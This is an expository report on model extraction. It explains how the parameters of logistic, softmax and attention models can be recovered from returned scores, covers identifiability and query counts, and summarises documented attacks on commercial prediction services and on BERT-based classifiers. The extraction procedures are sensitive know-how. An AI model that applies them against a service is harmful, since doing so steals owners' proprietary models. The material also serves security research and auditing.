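# Recovering a model's parameters from its logits or log-odds: how many queries it takes, and why a constant output defeats it

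## Returned scores, queries and what counts as recovery

Parameter recovery means reconstructing a machine-learning model's parameters from the answers the model returns. A trained model is a function with a fixed form and many parameters, which are numbers set by training. Companies often keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model through an interface. A customer sends an input and gets back an answer, in many cases with the numerical scores behind it. Because each score is calculated from the input and the parameters, someone who knows the form of the calculation can write the score as an equation with the parameters as unknowns, and with enough equations can sometimes solve for them. Computer scientists consider this the most demanding kind of *model extraction*, also known as model stealing.

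Most of the interest comes from security. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for extracting a model. A thief wants to use the model without paying for its design, data and training. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy to study in private, because the parameters make it easier to craft inputs that fool the original or to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, give spam filters and fraud detection as examples of models that must stay secret to work.

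Parameter recovery also has a use other than attack, although the literature on extraction is mostly about attackers. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to learn which aspects of a model are identifiable from behaviour alone. An outside auditor who can only send queries is limited to those aspects.

### Logits, probabilities and the hidden shift

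A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token it first computes a raw score for every candidate, the *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The cat sat on the", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials add up to 11.107.

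| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| sofa | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| roof | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of the probability. In each row it equals the logit minus 2.408, the logarithm of 11.107. Adding 5 to all three logits makes them 7, 6 and 5. Every exponential grows by the same factor, about 148, and so does their sum, so the probabilities and log-probabilities don't change. A learner who sees −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408 therefore cannot tell whether the logits were 2, 1, 0 or 7, 6, 5. The learner can recover only the differences between logits. For example, the logit for "mat" is 1 higher than the logit for "sofa" in both cases.

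With only two candidates, softmax reduces to the *sigmoid* function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), applied to the difference of the two logits. If "mat" and "sofa" were the only options, "mat" would have probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.731. The *log-odds* of a probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), undoes the sigmoid. Here log(0.731/0.269) = 1, the difference of the logits. Log-odds are convenient for setting up equations because they remove the nonlinear last step of the calculation. With three or more candidates, the log-odds of one token are still defined, but they compare it with all the others together. For "mat" in the table they are 0.687, which is not the difference between any two of the logits.

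The hidden shift also causes problems in practice. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, wanted the logits of image classifiers that returned only probabilities. The shift was the same for every class but changed from image to image, so they could not measure it once and subtract it. Instead, they subtracted the average log-probability over all classes from each log-probability. For one network, this reduced the average error in the logits from 4.98 to about 0.00001. The method worked because the true logits of those networks happened to average almost exactly zero, which the softmax formula does not guarantee. In the table above, the true logits average 1, so the method gives 1, 0 and −1, each off by 1.

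### What the learner may ask and see

In the standard setting, one party holds a model with secret parameters, and another, the learner, sends inputs and sees only the answers. Bhattamishra and colleagues use the term *value query* for an input answered with a real number, and they let the learner choose each input based on earlier answers. The answer may be exact or off by up to some tolerance.

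The inputs need not look like real data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues model extraction as a problem in which the learner may submit any input and pays for each query. They illustrate the value of choosing inputs freely with a classifier on a line that returns "no" to the left of a secret point and "yes" to the right. Querying the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so ten queries narrow the point down to about a thousandth of the original range. It would take on the order of a thousand random queries to reach the same precision.

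In that example the learner gets only a label, and each further digit of precision takes more queries. Interfaces vary widely in how much they return. Jagielski and colleagues list the possibilities from least to most informative: the winning label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. Language-model interfaces add other complications, such as a cap on how many tokens' scores one answer may contain.

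### Similar accuracy, the same function, the same parameters

A modest aim in copying a model is to roughly match its accuracy, though the copy may make different mistakes. This can take few queries. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number digits with 250 queries and a set of unlabelled images. The copy was right 95.8% of the time, and the original 97.4%. A stricter aim, called *fidelity*, is for the copy to repeat the original's mistakes as well.

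*Functional equivalence* is far stricter. The copy must give the same output as the original on every input, including inputs that nobody would send. Training a copy on the original's answers does not achieve this. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with a classifier of clothing images, training repeatedly on the same answers. Even when they fixed the starting weights and the order of the training examples, leaving only small irregularities in the graphics processor as a source of variation, agreement reached 93.7% on ordinary test images and 65.7% on random ones. An attacker who wants functional equivalence therefore has to work out the weights directly.

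The strictest aim is to recover the parameters themselves. For most neural networks, an attacker can't determine the exact parameters, because many different parameter lists compute the same function. From here on, *recovery* therefore means finding the parameters up to differences that don't change the function. This report uses functional equivalence and accuracy only where the parameters can't be recovered in this sense. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists accuracy, fidelity and similarity of parameters as separate measures of an attack.

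### Identifiability and symmetry

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two results:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + 5·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)

Suppose we list each neuron's two incoming weights followed by its outgoing weight, so that the parameters are (1, 2; 3) and (4, −1; 5). Listing the second neuron first changes the order of the six numbers, but the network still adds the same two terms, so queries can't show which neuron came first. Some changes to the size of the weights also leave the output the same. For example, doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight gives (2, 4; 1.5), which doesn't change the neuron's contribution.

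Changes of this sort are *symmetries* of the parameters. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them for the common building blocks. Renumbering works for any layer whose neurons all apply the same function. Rescaling by an arbitrary positive factor requires ReLU or a function that responds to scaling in the same way, while the S-shaped function tanh allows only a flip of signs. The catalogue also includes the hidden shift of the softmax. If the last layer computes each logit from its own row of weights, adding the same vector to every row moves all logits by an equal amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. That part of the weights therefore cannot be recovered from an interface that returns only probabilities or log-probabilities, however many queries are made.

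Zhao and colleagues describe a map that sends each parameter vector to the function it computes. Identifiability is a property of this map. For ReLU networks, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a parameter vector *identifiable* if every other vector that computes the same function differs from it only by renumbering and rescaling. Functional equivalence then amounts to recovery, because any copy with the same architecture and outputs must have the right parameters, up to those two symmetries.

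Some failures of identifiability are less harmless. In a small example from *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), the second of two hidden neurons has incoming weights 2 and 3 but contributes nothing to the output, so those weights could be any numbers. A model with a constant output is the extreme case of this problem. Grillo and Montúfar show that removing idle neurons does not always solve it. For certain architectures, they construct a region of parameters where no neuron is superfluous and yet a continuous family of different weights computes the same function. They also prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region of identifiable parameters. Both regions have positive volume, so neither case is a negligible exception. The theorems do not establish how often a trained network falls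 in either region.

Identifiability is defined for a learner who knows the entire function, so it doesn't measure how many queries it takes to learn that function. The number can be enormous. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks with 3k hidden neurons that output zero everywhere except on a tiny fraction of the input space, at most one part in pᵏ, where p is the number of values each input can take. To learn what such a network does, the learner has to query an input in that fraction, which in the worst case takes on the order of pᵏ queries even when the interface returns logits. For 8-bit image pixels p is 256, so with k = 3, or nine neurons, pᵏ is already about 17 million.

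### How many numbers the learner needs

For better-behaved models, counting the unknowns gives a first estimate of how many returned numbers the learner needs. If the model has P unknown real numbers, the learner needs about P independent returned numbers, just as solving for three unknowns takes three equations. With fewer, a curve or surface of parameter vectors usually fits every answer.

The number of queries needed depends on how many independent numbers each answer returns. A model with 12,000 unknowns needs about 12,000 queries if each answer is a single score, but 1,200 may be enough if each answer returns ten independent scores. The three log-probabilities in the table count as two independent numbers, because the probabilities add up to one and any two of them determine the third.

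P should also count only the unknowns that can be determined from the function. Grillo and Montúfar show that for nearly all ReLU architectures, this number is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one free scale. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters, including biases, but seven effective unknowns.

The mathematician Eduardo Sontag gave the rule a more rigorous basis in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*. He asked how many measurements determine the unknown constants of a system such as a cell's signalling pathway, but his argument covers any quantity that depends on hidden parameters and a chosen input. If there are r parameters, r well-chosen measurements are enough to distinguish all the parameter vectors near a typical one that can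 be distinguished at all. If the vectors may lie anywhere, 2r + 1 randomly chosen measurements are enough, and some systems need that many.

The larger figure comes from counting the coordinates of a pair of candidate parameter vectors. Together they have 2r coordinates, and each measurement that gives the same result for both imposes one equation on them. After 2r + 1 measurements there are more equations than coordinates, so for almost every choice of measurements, no two different vectors give the same results on all of them. The rule of thumb is therefore right to within a factor of about two, if its assumptions hold.

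Those assumptions are restrictive:

- **Exact arithmetic.** Sontag assumes measurements without error. Real interfaces round their scores, and a small error in a score can become a large one in a parameter when the equations are nearly redundant.
- **Generic inputs.** Sending the same query twice gives the same equation twice. The networks that output zero almost everywhere defeat the count in this way, since nearly all of their answers repeat the one fact that the learner has missed the exception.
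- **A known architecture.** Without the number of layers and neurons, the learner can neither write down the equations nor say what P is.

The 2r + 1 result also requires the answers to be *analytic* functions of the parameters and inputs, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Softmax and sigmoid are analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. Sontag gives a counterexample with a single unknown for answers that are not analytic. Let the secret be a positive number x, and let the answer to a query u be zero when u is at most x and nonzero when u is larger. A query that falls between any two secrets distinguishes them. But for any finite list of queries, all secrets larger than every query on the list produce only zeros. A learner who keeps raising u will eventually pass x, but no number of queries fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough, even though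 P is 1.

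## Logistic regression: each returned log-odds is one linear equation

Logistic regression is a common way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, the *bias*, and turns the total into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = σ(w·x + b)

The symbol w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … with one term for each input. The d weights and the bias make d + 1 secret parameters. Taking the log-odds of p undoes the sigmoid and leaves

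log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The learner chose x and can compute the left-hand side from the returned p, which leaves only w and b unknown. The equation is linear in them, so recovering the model means solving a system of linear equations.

### Three queries for three unknowns

Suppose d = 2 and the secret parameters are w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The learner sends three inputs.

| Input | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
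|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The first row gives b = 0.5. Subtracting b from the log-odds in the other two rows gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, so the learner has recovered all three parameters.

Two queries would not have been enough. The first two rows don't involve w₂, so a model with w₂ = 7 would have given the same two answers. No other pair of inputs would be enough either, because any two points lie on a straight line, and some linear expression equals zero only on that line. Adding a multiple of that expression to w·x + b changes the parameters but neither answer. A third query helps only if its input lies off the line. The input (2, 0), for example, would have returned log-odds of 4.5, which the learner could already predict from the first two rows.

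The argument holds for any d, because d equations can't determine d + 1 unknowns. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows that d + 1 queries are necessary, and that they are sufficient if no equation follows from the others. Random inputs meet that condition with high probability. No other w and b then fit the answers, so the learner recovers both exactly, even if w = 0 and the answer never changes. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a model with ten inputs takes 11 queries whether it was trained on a thousand records or a billion.

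Chandrasekaran and colleagues connect this result to *active learning*, the study of algorithms that choose which examples to have labelled. They measure an algorithm by its *query complexity*, the number of queries it needs to come within a chosen error ε of the right answer with a chosen probability. That number usually grows as ε shrinks, but a learner who solves the equations needs only d + 1 queries even when ε is zero and the required probability is one. The learner can also send all the inputs in a single batch, because none of them depends on an earlier answer.

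### More than two classes

*Softmax regression* extends logistic regression to c classes. Each class i has weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a logit wᵢ·x + bᵢ, so the model has c(d + 1) parameters. If the interface returns raw logits, each one gives a linear equation in wᵢ and bᵢ, and the two-class method applies to each class.

If it returns probabilities, the hidden shift gets in the way, because its size depends on all the parameters at once. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, remove it by subtracting the log-probability of the first class from each of the others:

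log pᵢ − log p₁ = (wᵢ − w₁)·x + (bᵢ − b₁)

These equations are linear again, but they determine the weights and biases only up to a shift common to all classes. The learner can remove this ambiguity by setting w₁ and b₁ to zero, which gives a model with the same probabilities as the original on every input.

The shift accounts for d + 1 of the parameters, so the learner has to determine the remaining (c − 1)(d + 1). Each answer supplies c − 1 independent numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough, the same as for two classes. With three classes and two inputs, the model has nine parameters. The answers determine six of them, which takes three queries at two numbers each. The query count is independent of the number of classes only because the interface returns a probability for every class.

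### The attacks of 2016

Tramèr and colleagues wrote about companies that trained models for their customers and charged for each prediction. They attacked Amazon's service, which used logistic regression, and BigML's, which sold access to decision trees. They had trained the target models in their own accounts on both services.

Before going online, they tested the method on their own computers. For two-class models it took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities matched the originals' to within 10⁻⁹. Their main softmax example, a model trained on census data, had 105 inputs and five classes, which gives 5 × 106 = 530 parameters. After 530 queries, the copy gave the same label as the original on every tested input, and its probabilities differed from the original's by less than 10⁻⁷.

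By the count above, 106 queries should be enough in exact arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues treated the answers as nonlinear equations and searched numerically for the best-fitting parameters, rather than subtracting log-probabilities. They didn't know in advance how many queries this would take, so they tried multiples of the number of parameters. Their 530 queries were therefore sufficient but not necessarily the minimum. Half as many already gave a copy that matched 99.96% of the test labels.

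They also tried to copy the same model without using the fact that it was a softmax regression. They fitted a neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 111,005 parameters to the answers from 5,300 queries, ten times as many as before. This copy was less accurate, matching 99.5% of labels, with probabilities off by about 0.01. Having fewer equations than parameters explains much of the difference. Each answer contains four independent numbers, so 5,300 answers supply 21,200, less than a fifth of the number of parameters. Many different networks fit those answers, and nothing in the fitting procedure favors the one that behaves like a softmax regression on other inputs.

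By default, Amazon's service sorted each numeric input into bins and gave every bin its own input of 0 or 1, with its own weight, so the attackers could not set the model's inputs directly. They first had to find the edges of the bins by changing one input at a time and watching for jumps in the output. For a toy model with two numeric inputs, the search and the equations together took 278 queries. A two-class model of the census data took 1,485 queries, which cost $0.15. A classifier of handwritten digits, with binning switched off, took 650. In all three cases, the copy matched the original on every tested input.

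Binning also creates a redundancy. Exactly one of each feature's bins is set to one, so raising all of that feature's weights by one and lowering the bias by one leaves every prediction the same. An attacker who sends only complete inputs therefore can't distinguish the two sets of parameters. But Amazon accepted incomplete inputs and set all the bins of a missing feature to zero, so an attacker could leave out every feature but one and get an equation containing only one weight.

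Decision trees need a different method, because a tree returns the same score for every input that reaches the same leaf, so there is no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf and varied the inputs to find where the score changed. They recovered a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves from BigML in 1,150 queries.

These attacks are old, but some of the interfaces they used have successors that return the same kind of score. Amazon Web Services (AWS) no longer accepts new users for the 2016 service and recommends SageMaker AI instead, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*. SageMaker's linear models return one score for a two-class model and one per class otherwise, as the examples in AWS's *Linear learner response formats* show. By default, the scores are probabilities, according to AWS re:Post's *linear learner multiclass classification prediction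 scores*. BigML's logistic regression also always returns a probability for each class, according to its documentation. Google's Prediction API, which Tramèr and colleagues examined but did not attack, shut down in April 2018, according to Google. Google Cloud gives April 2025 as the shutdown date of a later prediction service, which Vertex AI replaced.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

A service can keep returning probabilities but round them. In the worked example, rounding to two decimals turns the three answers into 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. Solving the equations then gives w = (1.95, −0.98) and b = 0.49, which are close to the true values. Rounding causes larger errors when probabilities are near zero or one, because a small change in p there means a large change in the log-odds. An answer of 0.50 could come from any log-odds between about −0.02 and 0.02, but an answer of 0.99 could come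 from any between 4.2 and 5.3. A learner can reduce the error by choosing inputs whose probabilities are near one half, and by sending more than d + 1 of them so that some of the errors average out.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their softmax attacks with probabilities rounded to two, three, four or five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on how often the copy's labels matched the original model's. BigML already rounded to five at the time, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

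A model that returns only labels gives no linear equations, because a label shows only whether w·x + b is positive or negative. Doubling w and b changes every probability except one half but leaves all the labels the same, so the learner can at best find the boundary between the classes, not the probabilities on either side. An older method by Lowd and Meek searches along lines for the points where the label flips. It needed about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues also tried *adaptive retraining*, which trains a copy, queries the points where the copy's predictions are least certain, and trains again.

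| Model | Answers | Average queries | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic | Probabilities | 41 | All tested |
| Two-class logistic | Labels only | 827 | Over 99% |
| Softmax | Probabilities | 260 | All tested |
| Softmax | Labels only | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |

Better algorithms from active learning narrow the gap between labels and log-odds for two-class models, but don't close it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one whose query count grows roughly as 2d·log(1/ε), so each further digit of precision takes the same number of extra queries. With 64 inputs, it took 900 queries to find the direction of the boundary to within 10⁻⁴, whereas a learner who sees log-odds needs 65 for the weights and the bias together. The researchers also tested a server that deliberately gave the wrong label 40% of the time. The attack then took 36,546 queries, which would cost $3.65 at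 Amazon's prices, too little to deter most attackers.

### A classifier on top of a public language model

So far the learner could set the model's inputs, or at least work out how the service produced them. Text classifiers seem harder because many first pass the text through a large neural network. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied classifiers in which that network is public. The owner takes an *encoder* such as BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and adds a classification layer trained on private data. This layer is a softmax regression whose inputs are the numbers in the embedding.

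To solve the equations, an attacker only needs to know the embedding of each sentence they query, which anyone can compute by running the public encoder. They don't need to find a text that produces a chosen embedding, which would be hard. If the embedding has n numbers, n + 1 queries are enough in theory. The proof assumes that embeddings are spread evenly over a cube, which real sentences don't guarantee.

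Ordinary sentences worked as queries in the experiments. One classifier labelled sentences as positive or negative and was built on a version of BERT with 768-number embeddings. For this classifier, 769 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on every validation input. A smaller encoder with 512-number embeddings took 513. For a three-class task, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used about twice as many queries as there were numbers in the embedding, again with full agreement. The extra queries help because rounding errors can make the smallest possible set of equations unstable. Since the queries were normal examples of the task, a service monitoring for strange inputs would have been unlikely to detect them.

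This depends on the owner leaving the encoder unchanged. Owners often *fine-tune* it, continuing to train its weights together with the new layer. The public encoder then gives only approximate embeddings, so the attacker's equations have the wrong coefficients. In the positive-or-negative task, agreement fell to 83% even with 1,821 queries. In the three-class task, it fell to 44% with 3,456 queries, where guessing would give about 33%.

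Fine-tuning also raised the classifiers' accuracy from 75% to 91% on the first task and from 43% to 83% on the second, so an owner has good reason to fine-tune even without worrying about theft. Against these models, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues first trained a copy of the whole classifier on the target's answers, then used the copy's encoder to solve for the last layer. With several thousand queries or more, the second step usually improved the copy's accuracy, by up to three percentage points. It needed no new queries because the attacker could reuse the answers from the first step. The copy still only approximated the target, since neither step recovers the encoder's new weights.

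## A single attention head: how pairs of tokens reveal the weights

The attacks on fine-tuned text classifiers could not recover the weights inside the encoder. Encoders like BERT are *transformers*, the type of network behind today's large language models, and the central component of a transformer is *attention*. In the simplest attention model, the whole calculation reduces to a sigmoid when the input has two tokens, so the log-odds method from logistic regression can recover every weight.

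### What an attention head computes

A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers and updates that vector by mixing in information from other tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show why this is needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. A model that processes text from left to right reaches "it" before the last word, so a good vector for "it" should contain information about both nouns.

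An *attention head* scores each token's relevance to the current token, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the tokens' contents using those weights. If "chicken" has a weight of 0.4, its content makes up 40% of the average.

The head uses three matrices, all set by training. The first turns the current token's vector into a *query* vector, which is unrelated to the queries a learner sends. The second turns each token's vector into a *key* vector. The score is the dot product of query and key, usually divided by a constant. The third matrix turns each token's vector into a *value* vector, which goes into the average.

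The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore merges the two into a single matrix that gives the score of any pair of token vectors. Running a model with the merged matrix would be very inefficient, but merging makes the head easier to analyse.

Bhattamishra and colleagues use the merged form. Their model takes any number of token vectors x₁, …, xₙ, treats the last one as the current token and returns one number. A d × d matrix W determines the scores, and a vector v determines each token's value, which is also a single number:

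sᵢ = xᵢ·Wxₙ

(α₁, …, αₙ) = softmax(s₁, …, sₙ)

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = α₁(x₁·v) + … + αₙ(xₙ·v)

For example, let d = 2 and v = (1, 0), and let the rows of W be (0.5, −1) and (2, 0). Suppose the input is (2, 0) followed by (1, 0). Multiplying W by the last token gives (0.5, 2), the first column of W. The scores are the dot products of the two tokens with this column, 1 and 0.5. With two tokens, softmax is the sigmoid of the difference, so the first token's weight is σ(0.5) = 0.6225 and the second's is 0.3775. The values are 2 and 1, and the model returns 0.6225 × 2 + 0.3775 × 1 = 1.6225.

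A learner who knows the form of this calculation must find d² + d unknowns, the entries of W and v. The learner can't recover the separate query and key matrices, because doubling every entry of one and halving every entry of the other leaves W the same. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, also try to recover W and v for the same reason.

### One token for the values, two for the scores

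Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that d + d² queries recover W and v exactly, as long as v is not zero. The learner may submit any real vectors as tokens, including ones that don't correspond to a word.

The first d queries contain one token each. A single token always has weight one, so W has no effect and the model returns x·v. Sending e₁ = (1, 0, 0, …) returns the first entry of v, sending e₂ = (0, 1, 0, …) returns the second, and so on.

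The other d² queries contain two tokens and recover W one column at a time. For column j, the last token is eⱼ, because multiplying W by eⱼ picks out that column, wⱼ. The first token is eⱼ plus a vector a of the learner's choice. The two scores are then

s₁ = (a + eⱼ)·wⱼ and s₂ = eⱼ·wⱼ

The first and last tokens share the attention weight, so the last token's score s₂ also affects the answer. If the first token is a + eⱼ, its score s₁ includes s₂ as a term, which cancels in the difference s₁ − s₂ = a·wⱼ. The first token's weight is therefore α = σ(a·wⱼ).

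The model doesn't return α, but it returns an average of two values that the learner already knows from v:

y = vⱼ + α(a·v)

Solving for α gives (y − vⱼ)/(a·v), and taking the log-odds undoes the sigmoid:

log(α / (1 − α)) = a·wⱼ

This is a linear equation in the d unknown entries of column j. With d linearly independent choices of a, the learner can solve for the column. Recovering W therefore means solving d separate logistic regressions without a bias, one per column.

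The learner can divide by a·v only when it is not zero. When it is zero, the two tokens have equal values, so their weighted average is the same whatever the weights. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by first finding a nonzero entry of v, say the p-th. To learn the entry of W in row i, the learner uses a = eᵢ if vᵢ is nonzero and a = eᵢ + eₚ if vᵢ is zero. In the second case, the log-odds give the sum of two entries of the column, and the learner subtracts the one in row p.

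The example needs this precaution because v₂ = 0. To learn W₂₁, the learner sends (2, 1) followed by (1, 0). The more obvious input, (1, 1) followed by (1, 0), would not work because both tokens have value 1, so the model would return 1 whatever W₂₁ is. The table lists all six queries.

| Input | Answer | Weight of first token | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | none | v₁ = 1 |
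| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | none | v₂ = 0 |
| (2, 0), (1, 0) | 1.6225 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | W₁₁ = 0.5 |
| (2, 1), (1, 0) | 1.9241 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | W₁₁ + W₂₁ = 2.5 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0.2689 | 0.2689 | −1 | W₁₂ = −1 |
| (1, 2), (0, 1) | 0.2689 | 0.2689 | −1 | W₁₂ + W₂₂ = −1 |

Subtracting within each pair of rows gives W₂₁ = 2 and W₂₂ = 0, which completes the matrix. The last query returns the same answer as the one before it, but it is still needed to show that W₂₂ is zero.

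Six queries for six unknowns agrees with the counting rule, as does the general case of d + d² queries for d + d² unknowns. The learner can send all the queries in one batch if it draws each entry of the vectors a from a normal distribution. With probability one, the vectors are then linearly independent and a·v is nonzero for each of them, so the learner doesn't need to know v before choosing them. No query is longer than two tokens, but the recovered W and v are enough to predict the model's answer to an input of any length.

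Bhattamishra and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that the attention head is this easy to recover. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons also consists of a matrix, a vector and one nonlinear step, but recovering it exactly usually takes extra assumptions because each of its outputs sums the contributions of many neurons. A two-token input to the attention head leaves a single sigmoid, which can be inverted. Learning the same head from random examples is much harder. The usual training methods aren't guaranteed to find the right parameters, and existing proofs that they do rely on restrictive assumptions about the data or the training.

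### When the head returns only a sign

The method above needs the value of y. Bhattamishra and colleagues also consider an interface that returns only whether y is positive. As with labels from a logistic model, the learner can't recover the length of v, but it can still recover v's direction and W if every entry of v is clearly different from zero.

For the entry Wᵢⱼ, the learner sends k·eᵢ + c·eⱼ followed by c·eⱼ, where k and c are two numbers. The model's hidden output is

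c·vⱼ + α·k·vᵢ, with α = σ(kc·Wᵢⱼ)

The learner varies c but keeps the product kc fixed, so α doesn't change. As c grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. If the learner has chosen the sign of kc so that the two terms have opposite signs, their sum crosses zero exactly once. The learner finds the crossing by bisection, and at that point α = −c·vⱼ/(k·vᵢ). The learner knows everything on the right-hand side, so it can compute α and divide the log-odds of α by kc to get Wᵢⱼ.

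The number of queries needed for each entry grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Estimating the direction of v takes most of the queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues do it by averaging over random one-token queries, and their bound on the number of queries needed for sufficient accuracy grows as d³/ε², where ε is the allowed error in W. The active-learning algorithm that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used could probably do this step with fewer queries, because finding the direction of v from signs alone is the same problem as finding the boundary of a two-class logistic model from labels.

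### Fewer queries for a low-rank matrix

In real transformers the query and key vectors are much shorter than the token vectors. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the token vectors in the original 2017 transformer had d = 512 numbers, and the query and key vectors had 64. Bhattamishra and colleagues give typical values for later models as 4,096 or 8,192 for d and 128 for the query and key vectors. If the query and key vectors have r numbers, W is the product of a d × r and an r × d matrix, so its rank is at most r.

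A low-rank matrix has fewer independent numbers than entries. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has rank one, its first row is (1, 2), and its second row starts with 3. The second row must be a multiple of the first, so the missing entry is 6 and doesn't need to be measured. A d × d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) independent numbers. For d = 512 and r = 64, that is 61,440, compared with 262,144 entries.

Recovering a low-rank matrix from a small number of linear measurements is called *matrix sensing*. In *ROP*, Cai and Zhang (2015) study measurements of the form a·Wb, where a and b are random vectors with normally distributed entries. We can get such a measurement from the attention head by inputting a + b followed by b. The same cancellation as before makes the log-odds of the first token's weight equal to a·Wb. The only change from the basic algorithm is that the last token is a random vector b instead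 of one of the eⱼ.

With fewer measurements than entries, infinitely many matrices fit the answers, and the learner has to pick out the low-rank one. Searching directly for the lowest rank is hard, so Cai and Zhang minimise a substitute called the *nuclear norm*. A matrix's *singular values* measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Minimising the nuclear norm tends to push small singular values to exactly zero. The problem is also convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

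Cai and Zhang prove that a constant multiple of rd measurements is enough to recover every matrix of rank r exactly, with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as the number of measurements grows. No method can recover them all with fewer than r(2d − r) measurements. For the attention head, adding the d queries for v brings the total to at most a constant times rd, which is the O(rd) result of Bhattamishra and colleagues.

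The size of the saving depends on the constant multiplying rd. In Cai and Zhang's simulations, 5rd measurements were enough. If that figure also holds for larger matrices, a head with d = 4,096 and r = 128 needs about 2.6 million queries instead of 16.8 million. For the original transformer's dimensions, the count falls only from 262,656 to 164,352. The basic algorithm needs fewer queries once r exceeds a fifth of d.

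The random vectors are essential because a learner who uses the basic algorithm to read only some entries of W, one at a time, may miss the important ones. Cai and Zhang give the example of a matrix with a single nonzero row. Its rank is one, yet the learner has to see every entry in that row because none can be worked out from the others. A measurement a·Wb with random vectors a and b mixes all the entries of W, so it can't miss the row.

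### Adding a feed-forward layer

In a transformer, the output of attention goes to a *feed-forward network*, usually with one hidden layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues extend their method to a model in which the head's average is a vector z of d numbers, and a ReLU network without biases turns z into the returned number. Subtracting two answers removes the ReLU step, which would otherwise seem to rule out solving for the attention weights.

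The learner sends an input X and then −X, the same tokens with every number's sign reversed. Each score is a product of two tokens, so the minus signs cancel and the attention weights stay the same, while the average z becomes −z. For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, since one of the two terms is always zero. Subtracting the second answer from the first therefore makes every hidden neuron linear.

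Suppose z is a single number and the network computes 3·ReLU(z) + 5·ReLU(−z). If z = 2, the answer for X is 6 and the answer for −X is 10, a difference of −4. For any z the difference is (3 − 5)z = −2z, so the pair of queries acts as one query to a plain attention head that multiplies z by −2. In general, the difference has the form of the single-head model, with a vector v that combines all the weights of the feed-forward network. If v is not zero, the earlier algorithm then recovers W with twice as many queries, 2(d + d²).

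The feed-forward network itself is a separate problem. One-token inputs bypass the attention weights, so the learner can query the network directly, but Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that some other algorithm can learn it from those answers. The candidates they name don't quite fit:

- One requires the hidden neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which limits the network to d hidden neurons. The original transformer had 2,048 hidden neurons for d = 512.
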